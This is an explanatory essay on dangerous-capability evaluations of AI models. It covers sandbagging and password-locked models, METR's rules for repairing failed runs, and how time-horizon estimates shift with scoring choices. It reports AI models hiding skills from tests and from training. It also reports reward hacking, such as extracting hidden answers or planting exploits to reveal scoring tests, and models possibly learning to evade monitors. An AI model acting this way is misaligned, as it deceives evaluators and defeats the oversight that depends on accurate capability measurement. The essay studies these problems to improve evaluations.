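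Taylor and colleagues concluded that removing concealment may be easier than detecting it. This is useful to our evaluator, who needs to know what the model can do more than why it failed. If she trains the model on a correct demonstration and retests it, she relies less on the assumption that it was trying. But two successes are not much evidence for the method, because a method that worked on only half of such models would still succeed on both a quarter of the time.

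The assumption matters because models may resist training as well as tests. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained to withhold a skill could keep it hidden during reinforcement learning meant to bring it out. Models also often recognise tests. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that AISI found Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, though recognising a test does not mean underperforming on it.

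### Planted and natural under-performance

Concealment that researchers train into a model may be easier to undo than concealment that arises naturally. Greenblatt and colleagues had first trained their models to do the task well, so the skill was probably easier to elicit than an ability nobody had trained for. A password is also a simple condition, while a real model's performance could depend on its situation in more complicated ways. In a toy experiment, very small models that the researchers had locked from the start of training took two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as those they had locked later.

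In other respects, planted concealment may be harder to undo or detect. Taylor and colleagues' first team was trying to defeat the second. It trained the underperformance directly into the models, so they did not need to reason about it in text an evaluator could read. If a model had to work out when to fail, its written reasoning might reveal the concealment.

Much natural under-performance involves no concealment. If a scaffold's summary leaves out a server password, the model fails even though it is trying. A password-locked model that answers short questions can't test for this fault. The evaluator needs a separate control for the scaffold, such as a long task that the model has completed in another scaffold.

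Good demonstrations can also be hard to get. Researchers can obtain them for school-level maths, but there may be nobody who can write them for open-ended research, and a model may be better at some tasks than any available demonstrator. Taylor and colleagues add that demonstrations from another model can disrupt a reasoning model's own way of working.

A failed positive control is more informative than a passed one. If a method can't recover an ability that researchers planted, an evaluator has little reason to trust the method's negative results on similar tasks. A method that does recover the planted ability may still miss abilities that are hidden differently.

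### Revealing a skill or teaching it

Fine-tuning can also produce the opposite error, overestimating what a model could already do. In the auditing game, training on one demonstration of tic-tac-toe brought most models close to 100%. Their opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the demonstrated moves, whatever it knew about the game before training.

On capture-the-flag tasks, one of the models that hid its ability scored 13 points higher with the password, but about 35 points higher after training on a single demonstration. The other 22 or so points can't have come from undoing the planted concealment. The training may have taught the model something, or brought out ability that the password did not. The researchers also kept whichever stage of training scored best on the evaluation, which tends to inflate the result.

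Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose to draw the line at what the model could already produce within a practical budget. Training that makes such behaviour more frequent is elicitation, and training that brings new behaviour within reach is creation. They show why the two can look alike. When reinforcement learning keeps a model close to its original version, the best it can do is to reweight the original probabilities. If p(y) is the original probability of an answer *y*, R(y) its reward, and β the strength of the pull towards the original model, the new probability q(y) is proportional to

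p(y) × exp(R(y) / β)

Suppose a correct exploit earns a reward of 1, anything else earns 0, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of success by about 22,000. A model that originally succeeded once in 1,000 attempts would now succeed about 96% of the time, even though training only amplified an existing ability. If it had originally succeeded once in a billion attempts, it would still fail almost every time.

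This suggests sampling the untrained model many times to check whether it ever succeeds. The result depends on the number of attempts, because a skill that appears once in 1,000 attempts will probably not appear in ten. A password-locked model may also fail all 1,000 attempts without the password, so the check can show that a skill was present but not that it was absent.

A second approach measures how much the model has to learn. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, count this in bits. Let ℓᵢ be the model's loss on training example *i* just before it trains on that example, and let L be the final model's average loss on new examples. The loss is 0 bits if the model was certain of the right answer and 1 bit if it gave that answer a probability of one half. The excess description length over *n* examples is

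EDL = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L)

Two models might each train on 100 examples, with the loss per example falling from 2 bits to 0.2. If the first model drops to 0.2 after a single example, its total loss above that final level is 1.8 bits. If the second improves steadily, its total is about 90 bits. Their scores before and after training are the same, but the first probably had the skill already and only needed to learn what the evaluator wanted. Donoway and colleagues illustrate this with the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4" and "a simple addition problem" are both correct replies, and one training example is enough to show which kind to give.

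*Bits That Count* (2026) reports that, across several model families and kinds of task, eliciting a skill took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, which have little room to store a new skill, closed up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one.

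However, a small number of bits does not prove elicitation, because some tasks involve little to learn. The winning moves in tic-tac-toe, for example, would also take few bits to learn. Answer formats cause a similar problem, because a model can improve quickly just by learning to write "The answer is" before its answer, without getting better at the task. Donoway and colleagues therefore advise scoring only the answer itself.

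The evaluator can also train the model on different tasks from the ones she tests it on, so that it can't copy the solutions. But Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* warns that the model might be underperforming only on the test tasks, in which case the training wouldn't correct it. In the auditing game, one model hid its ability broadly, and training it on a science question raised its capture-the-flag score by 17 points. Another hid its ability only on capture-the-flag tasks, and training it on other kinds of task didn't raise its capture-the-flag score.

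How much the distinction matters depends on who can train the model. If its weights are public, an attacker can fine-tune it too, so a skill that takes one demonstration to teach is nearly as worrying as one the model already had. If users can only send prompts, they can't use a skill that the evaluator taught the model. In that case, our evaluator should train on demonstrations from other servers with different flaws, and report the scores from before and after training separately.

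## Which failures evaluators may repair

Evaluators need a rule for which failures they may repair, preferably one they adopt before seeing any results. If they repair every failure, the model will get a perfect score, but without any repairs they may blame the model for faults in their own scaffold. The most explicit published rule is probably METR's elicitation guidelines, released in March 2024.

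METR wanted to measure what a model could do after moderate elicitation, without requiring the evaluator to do all of it. Someone might steal the model and train it further, and users of a public model will try many different approaches. A developer might also have adjusted the model to fail the test tasks while keeping most of the underlying skill. METR's shortcut is to do basic elicitation, then treat the remaining failures differently depending on how easily someone could fix them.

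METR's list of updates up to November 2026 includes no later version of the guidelines. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's current practice, which is a shorter form of the same procedure. METR staff choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures on a small set of tasks, then make about 1,000 runs on a separate, larger set. *model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a list of recommendations for AI companies, also recommends that evaluators look for spurious failures in transcripts and fix them. AISI has its own checklist.

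### Spurious failures, real failures and trade-offs

A spurious failure is easy to fix in a general way and does not reflect a limit of the model. Many are bugs, such as a scaffold that cuts off the end of the instructions, a scorer that rejects a correct answer, or a run that crashes. In *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (Filan, 2024), Barnes, METR's founder, said that a task might work on a researcher's laptop but be impossible in a data centre because a website blocks the agent as a bot.

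Other spurious failures come from the model's habits. It may refuse on ethical grounds, wait for an approval that never comes, or do half the task and suggest that somebody else finish it. The model may also fail because it lacks general information, such as today's date or how its tools work, which evaluators could supply by adding the same text to every prompt.

METR lists several signs that a failure is spurious. A bug fix, a little training data or some work on the scaffold removes it, and the same fix works on nearly all other tasks. If the cause is a habit, the failure recurs and mostly goes in one direction, and an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct it. For example, a model that always underestimates how hard a task will be has a correctable habit. But if it sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how many tokens an approach will take,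 METR counts that as a real failure.

The fix has to work on other tasks, so the diagnosis can be tested, as Popper's rule requires. A series of repairs that kept working on new tasks would be progressive by Lakatos's standard.

A real failure has no obvious fix, and it is unclear whether the model could easily learn the missing skill. For example, the model may misunderstand a technical concept, forget its goal or struggle to use something it read earlier. The name is slightly misleading, because METR also includes failures that better tools would prevent if those tools would take a lot of work to build. Calling a failure real therefore means that fixing it would take a lot of work, but not that the model can't do the task.

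A trade-off is a failure that is easy to fix for the task at hand, but whose fix might cause problems on other tasks. For example, an agent may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Telling it to hurry would help on this task but lead to mistakes on tasks that need care. Our evaluator's scaffold also faced a trade-off when it left the password out of its summary, because longer summaries keep more details but fill the model's context window sooner.

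### From the development set to the test set

The evaluator may tune her methods on a development set of tasks, but she takes the final score on a separate test set. She starts with basic elicitation, which requires the best available scaffold and a model with at least some training in following instructions and using tools. If she has several versions of the model or the scaffold, she uses the one that performs best.

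The evaluator then runs the development tasks and works through the main causes of failure. She must fix every spurious failure and make an honest attempt to fix the real ones. For each type of trade-off, she can either improve the agent on the development set and accept whatever failures of that type remain in the test, or decide in advance to repair that type by hand wherever it appears, including on the test set. METR's detailed steps allow the same advance decision for real failures, although its summary of the rules says not to correct those at test time.

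Fixing failures could go on indefinitely, because a run that gets past one obstacle often meets another. METR therefore lets evaluators stop once they have fixed all the spurious failures and addressed every other major type. If new types keep appearing, they can stop after addressing the five most important causes. This limit doesn't depend on how many failures each cause produces, so evaluators could stop after addressing the causes of 90% of the failed runs or of only 30%.

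METR allows evaluators to repair spurious failures on the test set, even ones they had not seen before, and any type of failure they chose in advance to repair. They can fix the cause and rerun the task, patch the problem and continue from that point, or count the run as a success. Machine learning researchers normally avoid changing a system in response to its test results, because that would tune it to the test. METR's exception is reasonable if the repairs are as general as METR assumes, since a general fix contains no hints about particular test tasks.

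If an agent scores much higher on the development set than on the test set, the evaluator may have tuned it too closely to the development tasks. METR suggests also testing a less tuned version, in case the tuning has made the agent worse on new tasks.

### Ten failed runs

Suppose our evaluator tests a newer model once on each of 20 servers that she did not use for tuning. The model captures 10 flags, a score of 50%, and she reads the transcripts of the 10 failed runs. While working on the development set, she had noticed that summaries sometimes lost passwords, and had written down that she would repair this by hand in the test. She had also noticed the model checking its commands too often, so she added an instruction to keep moving, which worked on the development set.

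| Run | What went wrong | Class | What she does | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scorer rejected the right flag because of an extra space | Spurious | Corrects the scorer and counts a success | 55% |
| 2 | The server crashed | Spurious | Reruns the task, and the model succeeds | 60% |
| 3 | The model refused | Spurious | Reruns with a version that has no safety training, which succeeds | 65% |
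| 4 | The model refused | Spurious | Does the same, but the model fails | 65% |
| 5 | The model stopped with most of its tokens left | Spurious | Tells it how many remain and continues, but it fails | 65% |
| 6 | The summary lost a password | Trade-off, chosen for repair | Restores the password and continues, and the model succeeds | 70% |
| 7 | The summary lost a password | Trade-off, chosen for repair | Does the same, but the model fails | 70% |
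| 8 | The model checked every command and ran out of tokens | Trade-off, not chosen for repair | Leaves it as a failure | 70% |
| 9 | The model misunderstood the server's encryption | Real | Leaves it as a failure | 70% |
| 10 | The model forgot a login page it had found | Real | Leaves it as a failure | 70% |

A colleague notices that run 8 was close to the flag and proposes doubling its token budget. The evaluator refuses because she had chosen to deal with excessive checking on the development set, so any cases left in the test count as real failures. If she had put excessive checking on her repair list beforehand, she could have continued the run. She could also have rerun it if the logs showed that somebody had mistakenly set the token limit too low.

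METR's rules still leave her free to report very different scores. She could have counted runs 2 to 7 as successes without rerunning anything, which would have given 85%. If she had also chosen to repair excessive checking, she could have reported 90%. If she had chosen neither trade-off, her reruns would have given 65%.

### Limits on the evaluator's discretion

A developer that wants to release its model has a reason to prefer a low score. METR therefore says that evaluators should not lower the total score through their choice of which runs to exclude or repeat. It treats a significant drop after such changes as evidence of gaming. Suppose a model succeeds in 10 of 20 runs, and four of those successes came from five runs on an unreliable machine. If the evaluator discards all five runs, the score falls from 50% to 40% (6 of 15). She may honestly distrust the machine, but the drop is still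 a warning sign under METR's rule.

The guidelines also make it hard to dismiss a success. To exclude a task because the model had memorised the solution, the evaluator needs specific evidence, such as long verbatim quotations from an existing solution. An unusually high score isn't enough. To change and rerun a task that seems too easy, she needs either a clear bug that makes it differ from its specification or a new human trial showing that it is significantly easier than the original trial indicated.

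METR also proposes that a third party read the test transcripts. Every run that counts as a failure needs a summary of what happened and why. The reviewer checks that each failure is real or a trade-off, and that the evaluator had an accepted reason to leave it. The accepted reasons are that the failure was new, that she tried to fix it on the development set without success, that her fix did not carry over to the test set, or that the failure remained after she dealt with the five biggest causes. Run 8 passes this review because her fix did not carry over. But the reviewer can't tell from the test transcripts how hard she worked on the development set.

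At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that any safety margin they added to the score is large enough. METR does not expect them to rule out every undiscovered trick, since another team that tried 100 strategies might find one that works. They only have to confirm that no known approach would predictably produce a large gain.

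An inexperienced team can make this declaration honestly because it knows few techniques. METR suggests checking it later by asking another team to improve the score and by comparing the projected performance with that of later agents. These checks would expose a poor declaration, but possibly only after the developer had released the model.

The companion protocol from METR (2024) gives some idea of how much effort should support the declaration. If a developer's team can't improve its model's performance much in a month, METR regards that as moderately good evidence that nobody else will make huge gains without a large effort. The team may still have missed a simple trick, and general progress in building agents may later make a difficult improvement easy.

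### How well the classes hold up

When METR published these guidelines, it had not carried out a full evaluation under them or tested whether the three classes behave as it expected. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". After METR tested OpenAI's o1 model, a staff member estimated that small amounts of effort could fix about half of the failures METR had classed as spurious in earlier models. By that estimate, the other half did not fit METR's definition of spurious, so an evaluator who counted every supposedly spurious failure as a success would have overstated the model's capabilities.

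The June 2026 experiment with agents that stop too early shows that evaluators can also mistake a spurious failure for a real one in good faith. METR lists giving up with plenty of tokens left as a spurious failure, but an evaluator who had only told those agents to work harder, without trying a fresh copy, could have concluded that the failure was real.

Whether a fix is easy also depends on who makes it. METR designed its protocol for a small team with about a month and a few million dollars. If a better memory tool would take that team a year to build, the failures it would prevent are real for the team, but a government with a hundred engineers might consider them easy to fix. The evaluator should therefore state how much effort she assumes and base that amount on the attackers she is worried about.

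The boundaries between the classes are blurred too, and two careful people could easily put the same run in different classes. METR lists trouble fitting the necessary information from a long task into the model's context as a real failure, but lists summaries that leave out important details as a trade-off. Our evaluator's lost password could fit either description. METR also says that a browser's failure to display one web page looks like a bug, but that evaluators should not treat it as one if the repair would help only with that page.

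Some weaknesses never appear as a distinct failure. A technique that slightly improved the model's reasoning at every step might raise its score a lot, but no transcript would show that the technique was missing. Sandbagging poses a similar problem because, under the rules, evaluators must leave a deliberate mistake alone if it looks genuine. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes another such problem, soft refusals, in which a model stops engaging with the task without explaining why. METR suggested, but did not require, running the whole procedure on a password-locked model as a positive control.

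### The upward bias

Repairing only failures raises the score even when the repairs do nothing, because each rerun gives the model another chance. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on every attempt, and the evaluator reruns a share *f* of its failures after a useless repair, its expected score is

p + (1 − p) × f × p

With *p* at 0.5 and *f* at 0.6, the expected score rises from 50% to 65%. In the invented test, the evaluator gave the model another chance in six of the ten failed runs, and it succeeded in three. That added 15 points, the same gain the formula predicts if the repairs do nothing. The formula probably overstates the effect, because failures tend to occur on the harder servers, where a second attempt is also less likely to succeed. But her result doesn't show that the repairs helped. To find out, she could rerun some of the failed tasks without the repair, or apply the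 general fixes to all 20 servers and run everything again. Rerunning everything might lower the score by chance, which could look like gaming under METR's rule.

Checking only failed runs also leaves false successes in the score. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an agent that was asked to summarise a book chapter. It read the chapter and stopped without writing anything, but the scorer gave it full marks. If two of our evaluator's successes were like this, her 70% should have been 60%. In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR called investigating only failed runs "a highly biased procedure". It now also checks runs for reward hacking, and the correction can be very large. METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at about 11 hours with cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours with cheating counted as success.

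The usual reply is that an upward bias is prudent when the aim is to show that a capability lies below some level. If the score stays below that level even when the evaluator counts every doubtful failure in the model's favour, she doesn't need to settle how to classify them. If the level of concern in the invented test is 95%, the result is negative however she classifies the runs, because the most generous score is 90%. If the level is 80%, she can't draw a firm conclusion, because her score of 70% is below it but the more generous scores are above it.

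METR takes this approach in its protocol, which it describes as a conservative early warning. It says the right response to a high score will often be to pause and build better tests, rather than take expensive precautions against a risk that may not exist. METR also warns that a developer under pressure could design the new tests to produce the result it wants.

A score with an upward bias is not necessarily an upper bound, because evaluators repair only the failures they notice and think they can fix. A better scaffold might still take the model beyond 90%. Barnes told Filan in 2024 that evaluators lacked good evidence for upper bounds. She would have been more reassured if a model could not learn some necessary skill, such as recognising whether a strategy is promising, even from training examples. But she said that in most cases, given a reasonably large data set, models learned such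 things about as well as people. Experience with GPT-4 was more reassuring, because users discovered fewer unexpected abilities after its release than METR had forecast.

An upward bias also makes comparisons between models less reliable. If an evaluator repairs failures more generously for this year's model than for last year's, some of the apparent progress will come from the repairs. She should apply the same repairs to both models and report the scores before and after.

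## Published evaluations whose numbers moved with the assumptions

The main measurement in METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, was a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, but other defensible ways of scoring the same test gave up to 5 hours 15 minutes. The report assessed whether this model, or any that OpenAI was likely to build in the following six months, could make AI researchers more than ten times as fast, or could get and keep the resources to run without human control. METR judged both unlikely.

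### How METR computes a time horizon

The 2 hours 42 minutes means that Codex-Max succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people that long. METR estimated this by giving the model 170 software tasks, most of which it had also timed people doing. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) explains that METR typically collects about four human attempts per task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. In METR's later set of 228 tasks, 29% had no valid timing, so METR used an expert's figure for those.

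METR then fits a curve for each model. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the method as logistic regression, which here predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. If *p* is the chance that a model succeeds on a task that takes a person *t* minutes, the curve is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

A stronger model has a higher α, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At a success rate of one half, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

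METR also reported that Codex-Max succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 30 minutes. This figure and the 50% horizon determine the curve, with β at about 0.57 and α at about 4.2. The curve gives the model an 88% chance of success on a 15-minute task and a 29% chance on an eight-hour one, so the model can still succeed on tasks longer than its 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. METR measures task length by how long a human takes, not how long the model works.

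The 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Much of this uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects all models similarly. If the task set contains unusually easy long tasks, METR will overestimate every model's horizon. METR can therefore compare two models on the same tasks more precisely than it can estimate either model's horizon.

### Four estimates for one model

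METR recalculated the horizon under different rules for handling faulty tasks and reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by exploiting the scoring or the environment instead of doing the task.

| Reward hacks count as | Seven faulty tasks | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (headline) | Kept | 2 h 42 min |
| Failures | Dropped | 3 h 28 min |
| Successes | Kept | 3 h 50 min |
| Successes | Dropped | 5 h 15 min |

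METR's staff found the faulty tasks when they read failed runs by an earlier version of the model. Some tasks had ambiguous instructions, and others assumed tools that the agent did not have. Dropping seven of them raised the horizon by about 28%. METR warned that this check was biased, because reading only failed runs reveals mistakes that lowered the model's score but not those that raised it.

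METR then dropped the same seven tasks from the results of GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model, and GPT-5's horizon also rose by about 28%, so the faulty tasks had not hidden a sudden jump from one model to the next. But the comparison can't show that either horizon is right, because a fault that affects both models equally leaves the ratio between them unchanged. METR needed both the ratio, to judge whether progress was on trend, and the horizon itself, to judge how far the model was from being dangerous.

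METR used a monitor based on GPT-5 to check 385 runs by Codex-Max for reward hacks. The monitor flagged 27, and staff confirmed 14 as cheating and re-scored them as failures. These were less than 4% of the runs, but re-scoring them lowered the estimated time horizon by about an hour and the top of its confidence interval from 10 hours to 6. The monitor had caught 95% of known hacks by other models. If it did as well on Codex-Max, it probably missed at most one hack, though it might do worse on a new kind of cheating.

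METR's headline estimate is the lowest of the four because METR made the correction that lowers the score but not the one that raises it. Readers can see this only because METR published all four estimates.

### Whether cheating should count as failure

Re-scoring successes as failures seems to conflict with METR's 2024 guidelines, under which evaluators should not use their discretion over runs to lower a model's score. An evaluator who wanted a low number could call every doubtful success a hack. METR said in its defence that it had re-scored only unambiguous cases.

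It also had a good reason to re-score them, since a model that finds the answer in a hidden file has not shown that it can do the task. But the model may have cheated because that was quicker, and might have solved the task in some of those 14 runs if the file had not been there. Counting all 14 as failures therefore gives a lower limit for the score the model would have earned without cheating, and counting them all as successes gives an upper limit.

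Publishing both limits shows readers how much depends on the choice. Publishing both was enough for Codex-Max, because METR would have reached the same conclusion from either one. When the conclusion depends on the choice, the evaluator needs new runs. If our evaluator's model reads the flag from a leftover set-up script, she can delete the script and repeat the task so that it tests the skill she wanted to measure.

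### Other ways the score could be too low

METR gave Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget so far. The model mostly used the tokens well, but going beyond 5 million added little, so the token limit probably did not lower the score.

To check whether its tasks could register a much higher score, METR also calculated the horizon of a hypothetical agent that matched the best real agent's result on each task. The horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. Both figures are too high for any real agent, because the luckiest runs were selected after the fact and may include cheating. They still show that Codex-Max had not reached the highest horizon the tasks could measure.

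Two other scaffolds did worse than METR's own. With OpenAI's Codex, the model's horizon was below an hour. METR could not use exactly the same tasks for this comparison, but it also found no advantage for Codex in a more careful test with GPT-5 in February 2026. METR suspected that Codex was designed for a different way of working. If so, its low score is only weak evidence that METR's scaffold was good enough, because a scaffold poorly suited to the tasks is unlikely to reveal an ability that METR's missed.

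Sandbagging was harder to check. METR thought the model could recognise its tests fairly easily. It examined 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning and found no sign that the model had considered underperforming. Its monitor flagged seven runs, all false alarms. In an earlier test, the monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. However, only 31 of the 81 transcripts came from METR's capability tasks, and the rest came from scenarios that test how a model behaves. The method also works only if a model that fails on purpose writes about it in its reasoning. METR described its evidence on this point as weak.

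These checks cover only the causes that METR thought of and could test in about two weeks. They measure the size of each known effect on one model, but not the chance that METR overlooked a larger one.

### OpenAI's assurances

For some assumptions, METR had to rely on the developer. It sent OpenAI a list of questions and published a summary of the answers. OpenAI stated that:

- it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, and had put no direct pressure on the model in training to hide misaligned reasoning;
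- the capabilities METR measured were consistent with the growth in training computation, and there was no particular reason to think the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than METR would assume;
- it knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results, and had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically;
- it did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, or let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight.

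OpenAI also gave METR confidential information about the assumptions behind its forecast. METR did not verify any of these statements independently and assumed they were true.

If both statements are true, they rule out some important errors. For example, METR's search for sandbagging is much more informative if OpenAI never trained the model to hide its reasoning. But the wording leaves gaps. A tool that raised the score by a third might not count as a drastic improvement, and OpenAI can't disclose a technique that nobody there has tried. An outsider can't check either statement from the test results, because the model would produce the same transcripts in METR's scaffold whether or not it had an undisclosed tool elsewhere.

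METR relied on OpenAI to know whether it was testing the right model. OpenAI identified the final version on 11 November, then warned the next day that a bug might have affected that version and that METR should ideally repeat its tests. Except where METR says otherwise, the published results come from tests run after that warning.

OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication and could have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions, but that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

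### From a time horizon to an upper limit

METR extended the trend in the time horizons of OpenAI's models over the next six months. It resampled its data many times and calculated a growth rate and a starting horizon for each sample. It also allowed for OpenAI having had an equally capable model internally 60 days earlier. The 97.5th percentile of these projections was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought that most projection methods would give less than 20 hours, and that even 20 hours was too low for either danger, partly because agents do better on its tests than in practice. Earlier agents could solve many hour-long coding problems but made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine.

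METR's four estimates matter more for this projection than for the current model. The most generous estimate is 1.9 times the headline estimate. If the projection rose in the same proportion, its upper limit would be about 26 hours, beyond the 20 hours that METR's argument covered, and the safety margin would be smaller than under the headline estimate. METR did not say that danger begins at 20 hours, and it considered even the most generous estimate far from concerning.

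A year earlier, in 2024, METR could not confidently set any such limit for OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, early models trained to reason at length before answering. Neither did better than the best public model METR had tested. But METR had only about ten days with them, and in that time a little work on the scaffold raised performance substantially. Many of the remaining failures looked fixable, and the models seemed strong at reasoning and planning. Their scores were poor evidence of their limits because performance was still improving when METR's time ran out. According to a METR staff member, other people's scaffolds considerably improved o1-preview's coding after its release.

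For Codex-Max, none of METR's checks suggested that the score was too low by more than a factor of two. METR also had a trend to extrapolate from several years of measurements, and OpenAI's assurances that nothing unusual had happened in training. The upper limit therefore depends on the trend continuing. METR acknowledged that an exceptional breakthrough or a very large increase in computing power could break the trend, and that it had been making projections for only about eight months.

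### New tasks change old scores

In January 2026, METR changed the tasks behind its time horizons. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes a set of 228 tasks in place of the previous 170. METR added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring contained errors or agents could easily cheat on them. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR then re-estimated 14 models, including these six:

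| Model | Old tasks (minutes) | New tasks (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The change in tasks moved GPT-5's horizon more than dropping the seven faulty tasks had. METR did not re-estimate Codex-Max, and the increases for recent models vary too much to convert its old score. Comparing GPT-5's new horizon of 3 hours 34 minutes with the 2 hours 42 minutes in the Codex-Max report would wrongly suggest that GPT-5, the older model, was better.

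The measured pace of progress also changed. Older models' scores fell and newer models' rose, so the doubling time for horizons since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two sets measure slightly different things, but it considers the new set better overall. An upper limit based on extending a trend also depends on the tasks used, as METR's forecast for OpenAI's models did.

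METR also moved from Vivaria, its own testing software, to Inspect, which AISI developed. To separate the effect of the software from that of the new tasks, it ran five models on the old tasks in both systems. GPT-4o and o3 had significantly higher success rates in Vivaria, where o3's horizon was 94 minutes, compared with 78 in Inspect. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was longer in Inspect, at 164 minutes compared with 122 in Vivaria. METR also compared three models on the new tasks and found almost no difference between the two systems. It attributes most of the changes in the table to the new tasks and random noise.

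### How long people take

Every time horizon depends on METR's figures for how long people need for each task. Those figures are least certain for the longest tasks, which most affect the scores of the strongest models. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in the new set that take at least eight hours, and had estimated the rest.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included. METR averages only the successful human attempts, and taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. For Codex-Max, that would mean a horizon of either 1 hour 10 minutes or 6 hours 13 minutes, a wider range than METR's four estimates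 cover.

The doubling time never moved by more than 10%, because multiplying every horizon by the same number leaves the growth rate unchanged. ErnestScribbler pointed out that it could change if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are compared with the easy ones. This can't be tested with the public data.

METR's formula also assumes the shape of the curve, with each doubling of the time a task takes humans reducing a model's odds of success by the same proportion. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape from the results of 26 AI models. They found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes, then get harder roughly as METR assumed. Their curve was more accurate than METR's at predicting results it had not been fitted to. They estimate that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes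 much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Codex-Max's 50% horizon lies above the flat stretch of the curve, but its 80% horizon, about 30 minutes, is at the edge of it. Where the curve is flat, a small change in the success rate corresponds to a large change in task length, so the 80% figure may be especially unreliable. METR's interval for that figure was 9 to 80 minutes.

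### When the choice of rule decides the result

By 2026 the strongest models were succeeding on most of METR's tasks, so the few that a model still failed, or passed by cheating, had a very large effect on its estimated time horizon. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributed the wide interval to the model being close to solving the whole set.

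METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how large. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in its ReAct scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would be used to score it. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
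|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | – |

Excluding the cheating runs left several of the most informative long tasks with no data. Excluding them also requires assuming that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on similar ones where it did not cheat. If the model cheated mainly when it was stuck, the exclusion makes it look too capable. METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. It added that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so elicitation choices influence this problem too.

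Publishing all the numbers does not help much when they range from 11 hours to more than 270. METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That conclusion may well be right, but an evaluation is most useful when a model departs from the trend, and an evaluator who uses the trend to settle an unclear result is more likely to miss such a departure.

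The same problem affects any attempt to check METR's forecast from November 2025. Two months after the forecast period ended, GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was below the forecast's limit of 13 hours 25 minutes if cheating counts as failure, and about 20 times higher if it counts as success. The tasks had also changed in the meantime. Even if the forecast held, one case would only weakly support METR's method, because a generous limit can hold even when the reasoning behind it is poor.

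A lower cheating rate in a later model would not automatically make its score easier to trust, because evaluators would have to work out whether the model had stopped cheating or was hiding it better. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour. If future models showed much less misbehaviour, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection.

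### Longer and more open-ended tasks

METR extended its measurements again in November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues reported that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, and others that are more open-ended and require judgement. One of these was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

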